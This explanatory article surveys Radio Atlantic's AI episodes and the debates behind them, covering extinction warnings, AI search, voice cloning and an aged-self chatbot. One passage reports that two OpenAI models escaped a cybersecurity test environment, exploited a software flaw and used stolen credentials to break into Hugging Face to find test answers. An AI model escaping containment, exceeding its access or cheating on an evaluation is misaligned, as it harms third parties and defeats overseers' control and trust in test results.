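# Radio Atlantic's episodes on ChatGPT, OpenAI and AI doomers (2023–2025)

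## What is Radio Atlantic, and which of its episodes are about AI?

*Radio Atlantic* is the weekly podcast of The Atlantic, an American magazine of politics, culture and ideas founded in 1857. Between 2023 and 2025, the magazine released at least seven episodes about artificial intelligence or the people who build and sell it. The first came out in March 2023, as Microsoft and Google were rushing to add chatbots (programs that answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language) to their search engines. The last, in November 2025, was about the fear that investment in AI had become a bubble.

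### The show and its hosts

The Atlantic's *Radio Atlantic* began on 21 July 2017 with a 67-minute episode and three hosts: Jeffrey Goldberg, the magazine's editor in chief; Matt Thompson, then its executive editor; and Alex Wagner, a contributing editor and CBS anchor. Through much of 2018, episodes were usually round tables with colleagues, lasting 40 to 50 minutes, on subjects such as immigration, shopping or the future of Europe. By that winter, Wagner was interviewing guests alone, often about Donald Trump's legal troubles. Isaac Dovere took over in 2019 and turned the show toward electoral politics, with presidential candidates such as Amy Klobuchar and Seth Moulton as guests.

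By late 2022 the show had no obvious regular host. Staff writers interviewed one another instead. Mark Leibovich talked with Tim Alberta about election workers, and Marina Koren explained space tourism to Adam Harris. The schedule was also irregular, with no episodes in the feed between 29 December 2022 and 17 February 2023, or between the end of March and the middle of May.

On 11 May 2023 The Atlantic announced that it would relaunch the show with a new host, senior editor Hanna Rosin, and release episodes on Thursdays from 25 May. The first AI episode came out before the relaunch, on 2 March 2023. Its description names only two staff writers, Charlie Warzel and Amanda Mull, who "discuss" the topic. This fits the format of those months, when colleagues usually talked to each other without a presenter.

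Most episodes under Rosin run 20 to 35 minutes, about half the length of the 2018 round tables. That gives an episode about AI enough time for one guest's view and some pushback from the host, but little else.

The show also draws heavily on the magazine. In a typical episode, a writer discusses an article they have just published in The Atlantic, such as Barton Gellman's profile of the investor Peter Thiel or Mull's complaint that modern sweaters are garbage. Rosin also brings in outsiders, including authors with new books, and some episodes are reported stories with no article behind them. But the AI episodes mostly follow the typical format. The March 2023 description points listeners to Warzel's article "Is This the Week AI Changed Everything?", and the episode on copied voices grew out of a feature he had written.

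### Why ChatGPT made AI everyone's subject

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a language model, which OpenAI trained on an enormous body of text by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text and adjusting it toward the right answer each time. People then rated sample replies, and OpenAI used the ratings to steer the model toward answers that users would find helpful. A model like this generates a reply piece by piece, based on what is likely to follow the text so far. It doesn't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine or a database, so some of its answers were fluent but false, as early users noticed at once.

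OpenAI had offered access to a model similar to ChatGPT's since 2020, mainly to programmers. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which anybody could use by typing into a box on a free web page. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, reported a million users within five days.

Lambert (2025) writes in *The Homework Machine*, a programme note for the Oklahoma public radio station KGOU, that students everywhere found ChatGPT hard to resist and that schools were still working out their response almost three years after its launch. KQED, the public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the launch also set off a frenzy of promotion and investment that pushed some technology companies' valuations to record highs. AI had mostly been a topic for the science and business pages, but now it concerned parents, teachers and anyone with a pension fund, the kind of readers a general-interest magazine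 has.

*Generative AI* is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Examples include ChatGPT and the picture generators DALL-E and Midjourney. *Voice cloning*, a branch of generative AI, uses recordings of a person's voice to make a synthetic copy of it.

The new attention also made an older dispute among specialists public. Some researchers think that advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Their critics call them *AI doomers*, an informal and often dismissive term. *Extinction risk* is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. *Present harms* are the damage AI does or could do now, such as fraud, surveillance, false information and lost work. Many people worry about both, but much of the public argument in 2023 was about which deserved more attention. That question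 was also behind the show's July 2023 episode.

### The AI episodes

The table lists the episodes from 2023 to 2025 that were mainly about AI or the AI industry. The last column paraphrases their published descriptions. The descriptions of the two February 2024 episodes and the January 2025 episode contain no explicit question, so the wording for those three is an interpretation of each episode's purpose.

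| Date | Episode | Guests | Length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2023 | "What AI Means for Search" | Charlie Warzel and Amanda Mull, staff writers | 20 min | How transformative are products like ChatGPT, and should people worry about them? |
| 13 July 2023 | "AI Won't Really Kill Us All, Will It?" | Adrienne LaFrance, executive editor; Charlie Warzel | 25 min | How seriously should people take warnings of extinction, and what else deserves worry? |
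| 8 February 2024 | "The Rise of Techno-Authoritarianism" | Adrienne LaFrance | 30 min | What is the political ideology of Silicon Valley's leaders? |
| 29 February 2024 | "The Lost Boys of Big Tech" | Kara Swisher, technology journalist | 32 min | How did the blind spots and enthusiasms of technology's founders shape the present? |
| 9 May 2024 | "The Chaos of AI Voice Cloning" | Charlie Warzel, before a live audience | 33 min | What happens when copied voices can fool friends, family and voters? |
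| 2 January 2025 | "Me, My Future, and I" | The creators of Future You, an AI project | 25 min | What is it like to talk with an older version of yourself? |
| 13 November 2025 | "What If AI Is a Bubble?" | Charlie Warzel | 28 min | Is the AI boom a bubble, and who suffers if it bursts? |

The seven episodes last a little over three hours in total. That figure is slightly too high, because the running times in podcast apps seem to include advertisements. The Atlantic lists LaFrance's techno-authoritarianism episode at 27 minutes, while other directories list it at nearly 30.

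The two episodes from February 2024 fit this list least well because they are more about the industry that makes AI than about AI itself. LaFrance discusses what she calls *techno-authoritarianism*, an antidemocratic, illiberal movement led by Silicon Valley's leaders. Swisher talks about her memoir, *Burn Book*, which goes back to the early dot-com boom. Both episodes are included because the character of the people in charge became part of the argument over whether to trust the technology. Counting strictly would exclude them and leave five episodes.

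"Me, My Future, and I" is the only one of the seven episodes that starts from a personal experiment instead of a controversy. Hanna Rosin talked to the makers of Future You and then to an AI version of her older self. According to her one-line summary on The Atlantic's list, the older self was 80, and Rosin "didn't like her."

The table leaves out a few episodes on related subjects. Gellman's episode on Thiel, from November 2023, is about the investor's politics and disappointments. In "What Does a Robot With a Soul Sound Like?", from February 2025, the sound designer Randy Thom discusses how to give a robot a voice. Episodes on smartphones and on the competition for people's attention are about older technology. No episode covered the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023 and his return within days.

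Two other podcasts from The Atlantic are easy to confuse with *Radio Atlantic*. Warzel's video podcast, *Galaxy Brain*, started in the week of the bubble episode. By early December it had released *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), an hour-long episode about people whose relationships with chatbots had gone badly wrong. From November 2025, then, some of The Atlantic's talk about AI appeared on *Galaxy Brain* instead of *Radio Atlantic*. The other podcast, Atlantic Re:think's *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, is hosted by Nicholas Thompson and appears among the magazine's sponsored material.

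The table's guest column lists Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, in four of the seven episodes and LaFrance in two. In five of the seven, every guest named in the description works for the magazine. The only named guests from outside it are Swisher and the makers of Future You. No description names a guest from OpenAI, Google or any other large AI developer, or a researcher who came on to defend their belief in extinction risk. Listeners therefore heard about AI doomers and AI companies mainly from journalists. This follows from the format more than from any decision about AI, since the show treats most subjects this way, but when two colleagues share an assumption, neither has a reason to challenge it.

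### How large a share of the show was this?

Episodes about AI make up a small share of Radio Atlantic. From Rosin's first episode on 25 May 2023 to 30 May 2024, The Atlantic released 55 episodes, counting one repeat and a couple from sister podcasts. Four of them, about 7 percent, are in the table, and the strict count is two.

The share was lower after that. Of the 36 episodes from 17 October 2024 to 22 May 2025 (numbered 94 to 129), only "Me, My Future, and I" is about AI. Ten have Trump's name in the title, in a period that included a presidential election and the start of a new administration. Across both periods, AI or its industry was the main subject of five of 91 episodes, about one in eighteen.

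The directory Play Podcasts lists 58 episodes of The Atlantic's *Radio Atlantic* for 2025, the most in any year. At least two, or a little over 3 percent, were about AI. After the bubble episode, the show finished the year with episodes on border enforcement, Thanksgiving cooking, Australia's social-media ban for children, an immigrant's dilemma, the Islamic State and the sale of Warner Bros.

These shares count only each episode's main subject, so they miss what guests said about AI in passing. The November 2023 episode on Hollywood after the strikes probably includes some such remarks, since AI had been one of the issues between the writers and the studios. Even so, *Radio Atlantic* did not follow AI closely. It returned to the subject every few months, usually when one of the magazine's writers had something new on it, and has continued to do so. The Atlantic's latest list includes a 2026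 episode with a "Godfather of AI" and another on the crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Reception

Most public information about The Atlantic's *Radio Atlantic* concerns its output. By May 2026 the show had 357 episodes and about 210 hours of audio, with a median episode length of 33 minutes, according to Play Podcasts. Another directory lists 362 episodes and gives an average of one every nine days since 2017, which is slower than weekly because of gaps before the relaunch. These figures don't measure listeners, and the long run suggests little more than that the magazine finds the podcast worth paying for.

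Even high listener ratings would be of limited help in judging the AI episodes. Apple Podcasts, one of the main places where people rate podcasts, collects ratings for whole shows, not single episodes. A score there mixes opinions of the AI episodes with opinions of several hundred others, mostly about politics, and with feelings about The Atlantic in general.

The AI episodes drew little published comment. No review, award, chart position, or citation by a journalist, scholar or AI researcher has been found for any of the seven. One plausible reason is that the episodes often repeat what the guest has already written. Someone who wants to quote or dispute Warzel or LaFrance can use the article, which is easier to quote than audio. Reactions to those articles don't show what listeners thought of the podcast.

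## How seriously did the July 2023 episode take warnings of human extinction?

"AI Won't Really Kill Us All, Will It?" came out on 13 July 2023, after prominent AI researchers had twice signed public warnings that spring. It was the only *Radio Atlantic* episode from 2023 to 2025 that was mainly about extinction or people losing control of AI.

### The two warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with backing from Elon Musk, published the first warning on 22 March 2023. Its open letter asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs wouldn't stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to make them. Musk signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the eminent AI academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, more than 30,000 people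 eventually signed, and the labs ignored them. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might one day replace humanity.

The second warning, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May, dealt only with extinction. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading labs. Another signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, who had just left Google to talk freely about the dangers.

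Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explained that the statement was so short because its signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions." The short text was easy to sign, but it was hard to assess because it showed only that some very well-informed people were frightened, not how likely they thought extinction was or how it would happen.

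### Preachers or marketers

Hanna Rosin opened the episode with a childhood memory of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about ordinary people in Lawrence, Kansas, living through a nuclear war. She then quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a nonprofit to study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In his account, the danger builds gradually rather than through a sudden attack, as people hand over more and more of the world's work to AI until the systems could kill everyone if they ever tried to.

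*The Day After* is an awkward match for Christiano's scenario. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat*, a response to the one-sentence statement, argues that comparing AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Its subtitle compares AI with nuclear winter, the slower disaster that might follow a nuclear war, and Christiano's scenario is closer to that. Still, the film is a useful reminder that a melodramatic warning can be about a real danger. According to spearoflugh, in *The Way After*, more than 100 million people watched it, and historians broadly agree that it hastened Ronald Reagan's turn toward disarmament.

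Rosin asked Adrienne LaFrance and Charlie Warzel whether the doomers were like street preachers announcing the end of the world or were canny marketers. It's a good question for a short conversation, but both answers explain why somebody might issue such a warning without its being true. The choice leaves out people who have looked at the evidence and come away worried.

LaFrance had already taken a different position in an article for the magazine. WNYC's *A Call for a Humanist Movement to Balance AI* (2023), a radio interview from that June, introduced her argument that the age of AI needs its own Ralph Waldo Emerson, the American essayist who championed self-reliance. Her argument concerns what happens to human thought and culture, and it assumes that humanity survives.

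Three claims recurred in the episode: that the warnings serve as marketing, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and that present harms deserve attention first. Each claim needs different evidence, though the three are easy to confuse.

### Do the warnings serve as marketing?

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had argued that AI companies benefit from fear of their product in a column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be." Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about it that April in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* By this argument, a company that warns of its product's terrible power is also advertising that power, and a manager who believes the warning may be afraid to go without the product. An essay in Flux adds a second motive, that executives sacrifice far less by talking about a hypothetical catastrophe than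 by dealing with the harm their products are already doing.

The two documents from 2023 offer some support for this. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement, which required no action from them, but none of them signed the letter calling for a halt to training runs like theirs.

But many of the people giving the warnings had nothing to sell. Bengio and Russell are professors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, left in 2024 and was ready to forfeit shares worth most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticize the company. In October 2025 more than 700 people, including Nobel laureates and religious figures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reports that the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus on safety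 and the public approved. Calling for a ban would be an odd way to promote an industry whose largest companies are trying to build superintelligence. The fear is also much older than the companies, since Alan Turing was predicting in the 1950s that machines might end up in charge.

Merchant's argument doesn't apply to independent people. They also have motives, such as selling books or attracting donors, but those motives don't depend on anyone buying a chatbot.

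A harder case is "Pacing the Frontier," a letter that employees of the AI companies published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

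The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment while taking a cybersecurity test. The models had found an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers.

These signatories have a stake in the matter, since they work for the companies, many presumably own shares in them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count from the letter's first day, in which signatories made up nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff but only 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The total number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

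Even so, marketing is a poor explanation of what they wrote, since a campaign to sell AI through fear would surely have been blunter. The drafters avoided spelling out the threat to human survival, and thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks they did so to get more people to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for years, complained of "softpedaling." Because of this caution, the letter is good evidence that many insiders worry about the speed of development, but weaker evidence that they expect extinction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree among themselves.

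By 2026 critics were making a different accusation, *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves. Anthropic might be able to afford demanding safety checks that would ruin a small competitor. On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or each other. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House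 adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

Sacks had already asked in September why the companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, an argument that Bolt (2026) presents with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The usual answer, that a company that slows down alone gives up its lead to a less careful one, is reasonable but incomplete, because companies can and do stop for a while. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

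People outside the administration were also suspicious of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Donald Trump was foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but he also didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

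Karpf's position shows that even if the charge of regulatory capture is right, it doesn't establish that the extinction warnings are marketing. Someone can think both that the danger is real and that Amodei is the wrong person to write the rules. A company's self-interest is a good reason to check its proposals line by line, but it is very little evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

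Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested this claim, at least in part, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't adjust the hypotheses to fit the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or stressed its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them.

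Participants who saw the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about bias, false information and lost jobs barely changed. This is evidence against the claim that such warnings distract ordinary readers from immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with. Emma Hoes was not sympathetic to the doomers. In her announcement of the paper, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom."

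So the claim looks wrong about how one headline affects one reader. The claim people usually have in mind differs from this in two ways. First, the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and months of repetition might have a different effect. Second, and I think more important for the argument, worry isn't scarce in the way that time is.

A survey participant can become more anxious about every risk at once, but a congressional committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon for voice-cloning fraud, and an editor has only so many reporters. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study legislators or newsrooms. Testing the claim on them would mean comparing hearings, bills and news coverage before and after the warnings of 2023. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less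 alert to current ones.

Some evidence also suggests that extinction warnings hold too little public attention to crowd out much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such messages haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the scenario to their own lives. Concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize people about AI, so they were looking for effective messages, and they favored the nearer harms.

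Politicians haven't been especially easy to mobilize either. When technology executives called for regulation in September 2026, Trump and Congress were in no hurry to respond, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This doesn't settle whether the warnings took time away from dealing with fraud or surveillance.

### Should present harms come first?

Perhaps they should, but that is a claim about priorities rather than about how likely extinction is. A person could put the chance at 10 percent and still start with fraud, because police and banks know what to do about it. Another could put it at 1 percent and start with extinction, because a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people works out to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

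Soares says, in reply to those who would wait for proof, that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately. In a 2025 interview with the Carnegie Endowment, he added that intelligence may have thresholds, as it seems to have had in human evolution, and that nobody knows how close AI is to one. Society can compensate fraud victims and rewrite a bad law after the fact, but it could not undo its own destruction, so he thinks the work of preventing it has to begin before the danger is proven.

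The best counterargument is that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued with his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Engineers can estimate a bridge's chance of collapse because they have records of other bridges and a well-tested theory of loads. Forecasters of extinction have no past cases to count and no agreed theory, so the 1 percent in the calculation above could be a thousand times too high or a hundred times too low. The figure of 80 million deaths depends on that 1 percent and is just as unreliable. Researchers can, however, count the victims of present harms and test remedies.

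Neither reply refutes the other, because Soares can say that not knowing the odds is a reason for caution, and Narayanan can say that the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction on almost any technology. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) put Narayanan in conversation with Kokotajlo to look for common ground. *Radio Atlantic* listeners didn't get that kind of exchange in July 2023.

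The Hugging Face breach has since blurred the line between the two kinds of harm. It was a present harm with a real victim, of just the type that people worried about extinction had been predicting. The Flux essay found no obvious path from current models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. The breach is some evidence against the second part of that claim, because OpenAI's models escaped their enclosure and broke into another company, pursuing their goal in a way nobody wanted. However, they were cheating on a test, which is far from trying to kill anyone, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself.

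### How Warzel's treatment of doomers changed

The Atlantic's coverage had begun to shift before then. In August 2025 the magazine published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), whose subtitle described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss."

Warzel continued to discuss the subject on *Galaxy Brain*, where his guests included the writer Jasmine Sun, in February 2026, and the television host Chris Hayes. In the Hayes episode, according to StationLM's automatic transcript, *Chris Hayes on Calibrating Your AI Anxiety*, Warzel suggested that some skeptics had their fingers in their ears and were waiting for AI to pass, while other people believed it was very dangerous. He asked why nobody could have a regular conversation about it, whereas in 2023 the question had been what was wrong with the doomers. Hayes answered that discussion of any transformative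 technology tends to go a little berserk, and that the competition for attention makes it worse because people notice the boldest claims.

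## What did the show say about AI in search, cloned voices and schools?

The July 2023 episode was about what AI might do to humanity, but three others were about things people could already use it for: search engines (March 2023), cloned voices (May 2024) and a chatbot that plays the user's older self (January 2025). *Radio Atlantic* seems to have made no episode about AI in schools, and none mainly about AI and jobs. The magazine did cover AI in schools in print, where Rosario (2025), in *I'm a High Schooler. AI Is Demolishing My Education*, lamented the end of critical thinking in the classroom. The show ran a two-part series that same month, but The Atlantic's *Testing Teachers for 'Wokeness'* (2025) is about a political test for teachers in Oklahoma rather than AI.

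### Skynet or Clippy

In early February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced within a day of each other that they were bringing chatbots to search. Google called its chatbot Bard. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into Bing, which was a much smaller search engine than Google's. The title of Charlie Warzel's article "Is This the Week AI Changed Everything?" refers to that week.

By the time the episode came out on 2 March, both products had run into problems. A Google advertisement for Bard had included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft had limited the length of Bing conversations because the chatbot behaved strangely in long ones. In one, it declared its love for a New York Times columnist.

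The Atlantic's description of *What AI Means for Search* (2023) includes the question of whether the tools were "a new Skynet or just a new Clippy." Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war to get rid of people. Clippy was a cartoon paper clip that popped up in Microsoft Office from the late 1990s, offering help with letters that users mostly wanted to write themselves. Microsoft eventually dropped it. The joke was more pointed in 2023 because Microsoft was again offering an assistant that few people had asked for. The description doesn't include Warzel and Amanda Mull's answer, which is in the recording.

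An ordinary search engine copies web pages in advance, indexes their words and ranks the matching pages when someone types a query. The user gets a list of links with a line or two from each page, and has to decide which to open and whether to believe what they say.

A chatbot connected to a search engine starts in much the same way, by turning the question into one or more queries and retrieving some pages. Software then feeds the question and passages from those pages to the language model, which writes a single answer, usually with a few links. This saves the user a lot of reading but adds new sources of error. The search may find a poor page, or the model may garble a good one or fill a gap with something that no page contains, and the answer sounds equally confident in all three cases.

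In March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested eight chatbots for Columbia Journalism Review. They gave the chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The chatbots got more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries wrong, and their answers rarely expressed uncertainty.

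Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so that test probably makes the tools look worse than they are in daily use. Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a test closer to daily use, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with sources, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent. The companies have since replaced the products tested in both studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Still, a listener in March 2023 would have been right to worry more about wrong answers than about Skynet.

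The bigger change may be to the websites that supply the answers. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' Google searches in March 2025 and found that about 18 percent produced an AI summary above the links. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary 1 percent of the time. Part of the gap may arise because Google tends to show summaries for simple questions that need less reading anyway. But losing even part of that traffic is serious for a publisher that depends on advertising.

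Publishers can't easily stop AI companies from using their work. Columbia Journalism Review reports that many chatbots appear to use material from sites that have blocked the programs collecting it. Testimony in Google's antitrust case revealed that the company can use a publisher's work in AI summaries even if the publisher has opted out of AI training. Some publishers have sold licenses instead. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* lists The Atlantic itself among those with an OpenAI agreement, while The New York Times has sued OpenAI and licensed its work to Amazon.

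By mid-2026 Google had gone further, with a search bar that writes an answer in place of links. The host of WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* called this a "brave new world." Clippy is a poor comparison for a product that changes how hundreds of millions of people reach the rest of the web. Skynet is no better, because this product harms publishers by working as its makers intended.

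### How to copy a voice

"The Chaos of AI Voice Cloning" came from an article and a stage show, both on 4 May 2024. Warzel (2024) asked in *ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones* whether the founders of a tiny start-up were ready for the chaos they were unleashing. He and Hanna Rosin discussed it that evening at a festival run by the Seattle public broadcaster Cascade PBS, and cloned their own voices for the occasion.

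ElevenLabs hopes eventually to translate speech into other languages as people talk, and in the meantime to improve the dubbing of films and television. Some authors use its software for audiobooks, and The Atlantic uses it for audio versions of its articles. Anyone could clone a voice with the software for $22 a month, according to Cascade PBS's *AI is already impacting the 2024 elections. Experts are nervous* (2024).

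Systems differ in detail, but cloning usually works like this:

1. A company trains a model on a very large collection of recordings from many speakers, together with transcripts. The model learns how written words correspond to sounds, and how those sounds vary from one speaker to another.
2. The user uploads a sample of the voice to copy. Software turns it into a string of numbers that captures features such as pitch, timbre and accent. A minute or two of clear speech is often enough, because the model already knows how people talk in general and needs only to learn how this person differs.
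3. The user types what the clone should say. The model uses the text and the numbers together to predict the sound of that voice reading those words.
4. A final program converts the prediction into an audio file.

None of these steps requires the speaker's cooperation. The journalist Evan Ratliff told the podcast Clearer Thinking that many cloning programs have no controls, and that others just have a box to tick saying you have permission. Consumer Reports looked at six products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying somebody else's voice.

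### What the audience heard

Rosin played three clips of Joe Biden, one made with ElevenLabs' software, and asked the audience to pick the fake. They split fairly evenly among the three. She then played two clips of herself saying the same phrase, one real and one cloned, and they split again. Cascade PBS reported that the fake Biden clip fooled about two-thirds of the room.

With three clips, guessing would make two-thirds of the audience wrong, so the result fits an audience that couldn't hear the difference, or one that could hear it a little. If a tenth of the audience could tell and the rest guessed, 40 percent would choose correctly, which is hard to distinguish from an even three-way split without a proper count.

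Other features of the test make its result hard to generalize. Whoever chose the clips may have picked a very good fake or an odd-sounding recording of the real Biden. A theater's loudspeakers can hide flaws that headphones would expose. The audience also knew that one clip was fake, while a voter who picks up the phone has no such warning and would presumably do worse. The test was a good demonstration that a cheap fake could pass in a room full of attentive people, but it couldn't establish how often fakes pass in general.

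Barrington, Cooper and Farid have since measured this more carefully in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025). They found that listeners thought a clone and its original were the same person about 80 percent of the time. Listeners asked whether a voice was real or artificial recognized the artificial ones only about 60 percent of the time.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues reported something similar that year in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*. Their participants judged 58 percent of the clones to be human, but only 62 percent of the real voices, so they failed to recognize a real voice as human more than a third of the time.

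That complicates the one reassurance Warzel offered on stage. He thought the only real protection was that people are "generally pretty dubious of most things," and more so than in 2016. Doubt helps against fakes, but someone who doubts every recording will also dismiss real ones, which helps a politician caught on tape claim that the tape is fake.

### Voters and families

The festival's podcast page, Cascade PBS's *How AI propaganda influences America's political system* (2024), presents the conversation as being about elections. Its main example was a robocall that about 5,000 people in New Hampshire received two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. A voice like Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a Democratic consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician to make the recording, and later claimed that he'd wanted to warn people about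 such technology.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices, so Cascade PBS was slightly too strong when it later wrote that there was no real regulation of AI audio. After the ruling, the commission fined Kramer $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025, so the best-known case of its kind has left the law rather unclear.

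Warzel specifically feared a clip that would come out just before the November election and be the last thing somebody heard before voting. "It only takes one," he said, but added that the technology was some way short of a "godlike ability to change reality." No such clip is known to have decided a race that November. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who are skeptical of extinction forecasts, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and concluded that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their study can't rule out an effect on a close local race, but it suggests that the episode overstated the risk to voters.

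Its briefer remarks about fraud have held up better. Cascade PBS mentioned fake kidnappings and tricks on banks. On Clearer Thinking, Ratliff described how scammers copy a voice from social media, find the person's relatives and call them in tears asking for money. A cloned voice is more likely to work in such a call than in an election, because it has to convince only one frightened person for a few minutes and a poor phone line helps hide its flaws.

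In mid-2025 an unknown person imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated. Even so, trying this would once have taken a gifted impressionist.

### Talking to yourself at 80

In "Me, My Future, and I," Rosin met an AI version of her older self through Future You, a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This was the closest the show came to an episode on chatbots as companions.

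Future You asks users about their lives, values and hopes. A language model then invents memories that connect the user's present with old age, and the chatbot answers as someone who has lived them, next to an artificially aged photograph of the user. The memories are a plausible story based on a few answers, not a forecast, so a user who dislikes the result may be reacting to a stereotype of people like them.

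Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues tested the system in *Future You* (2024) with 344 people. In the standard version, users aged 18 to 30 talked to a simulation of themselves at 60. After one short conversation, users reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of connection to their future selves, which psychologists associate with better long-term decisions. The researchers measured these effects right after the chat, so the study doesn't show whether they lasted.

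A half-hour conversation is also very different from a companion available all night. Two of Future You's makers, Pat Pataranutaporn and Pattie Maes, later worked with OpenAI on a four-week trial of everyday chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different types of chatbot and conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

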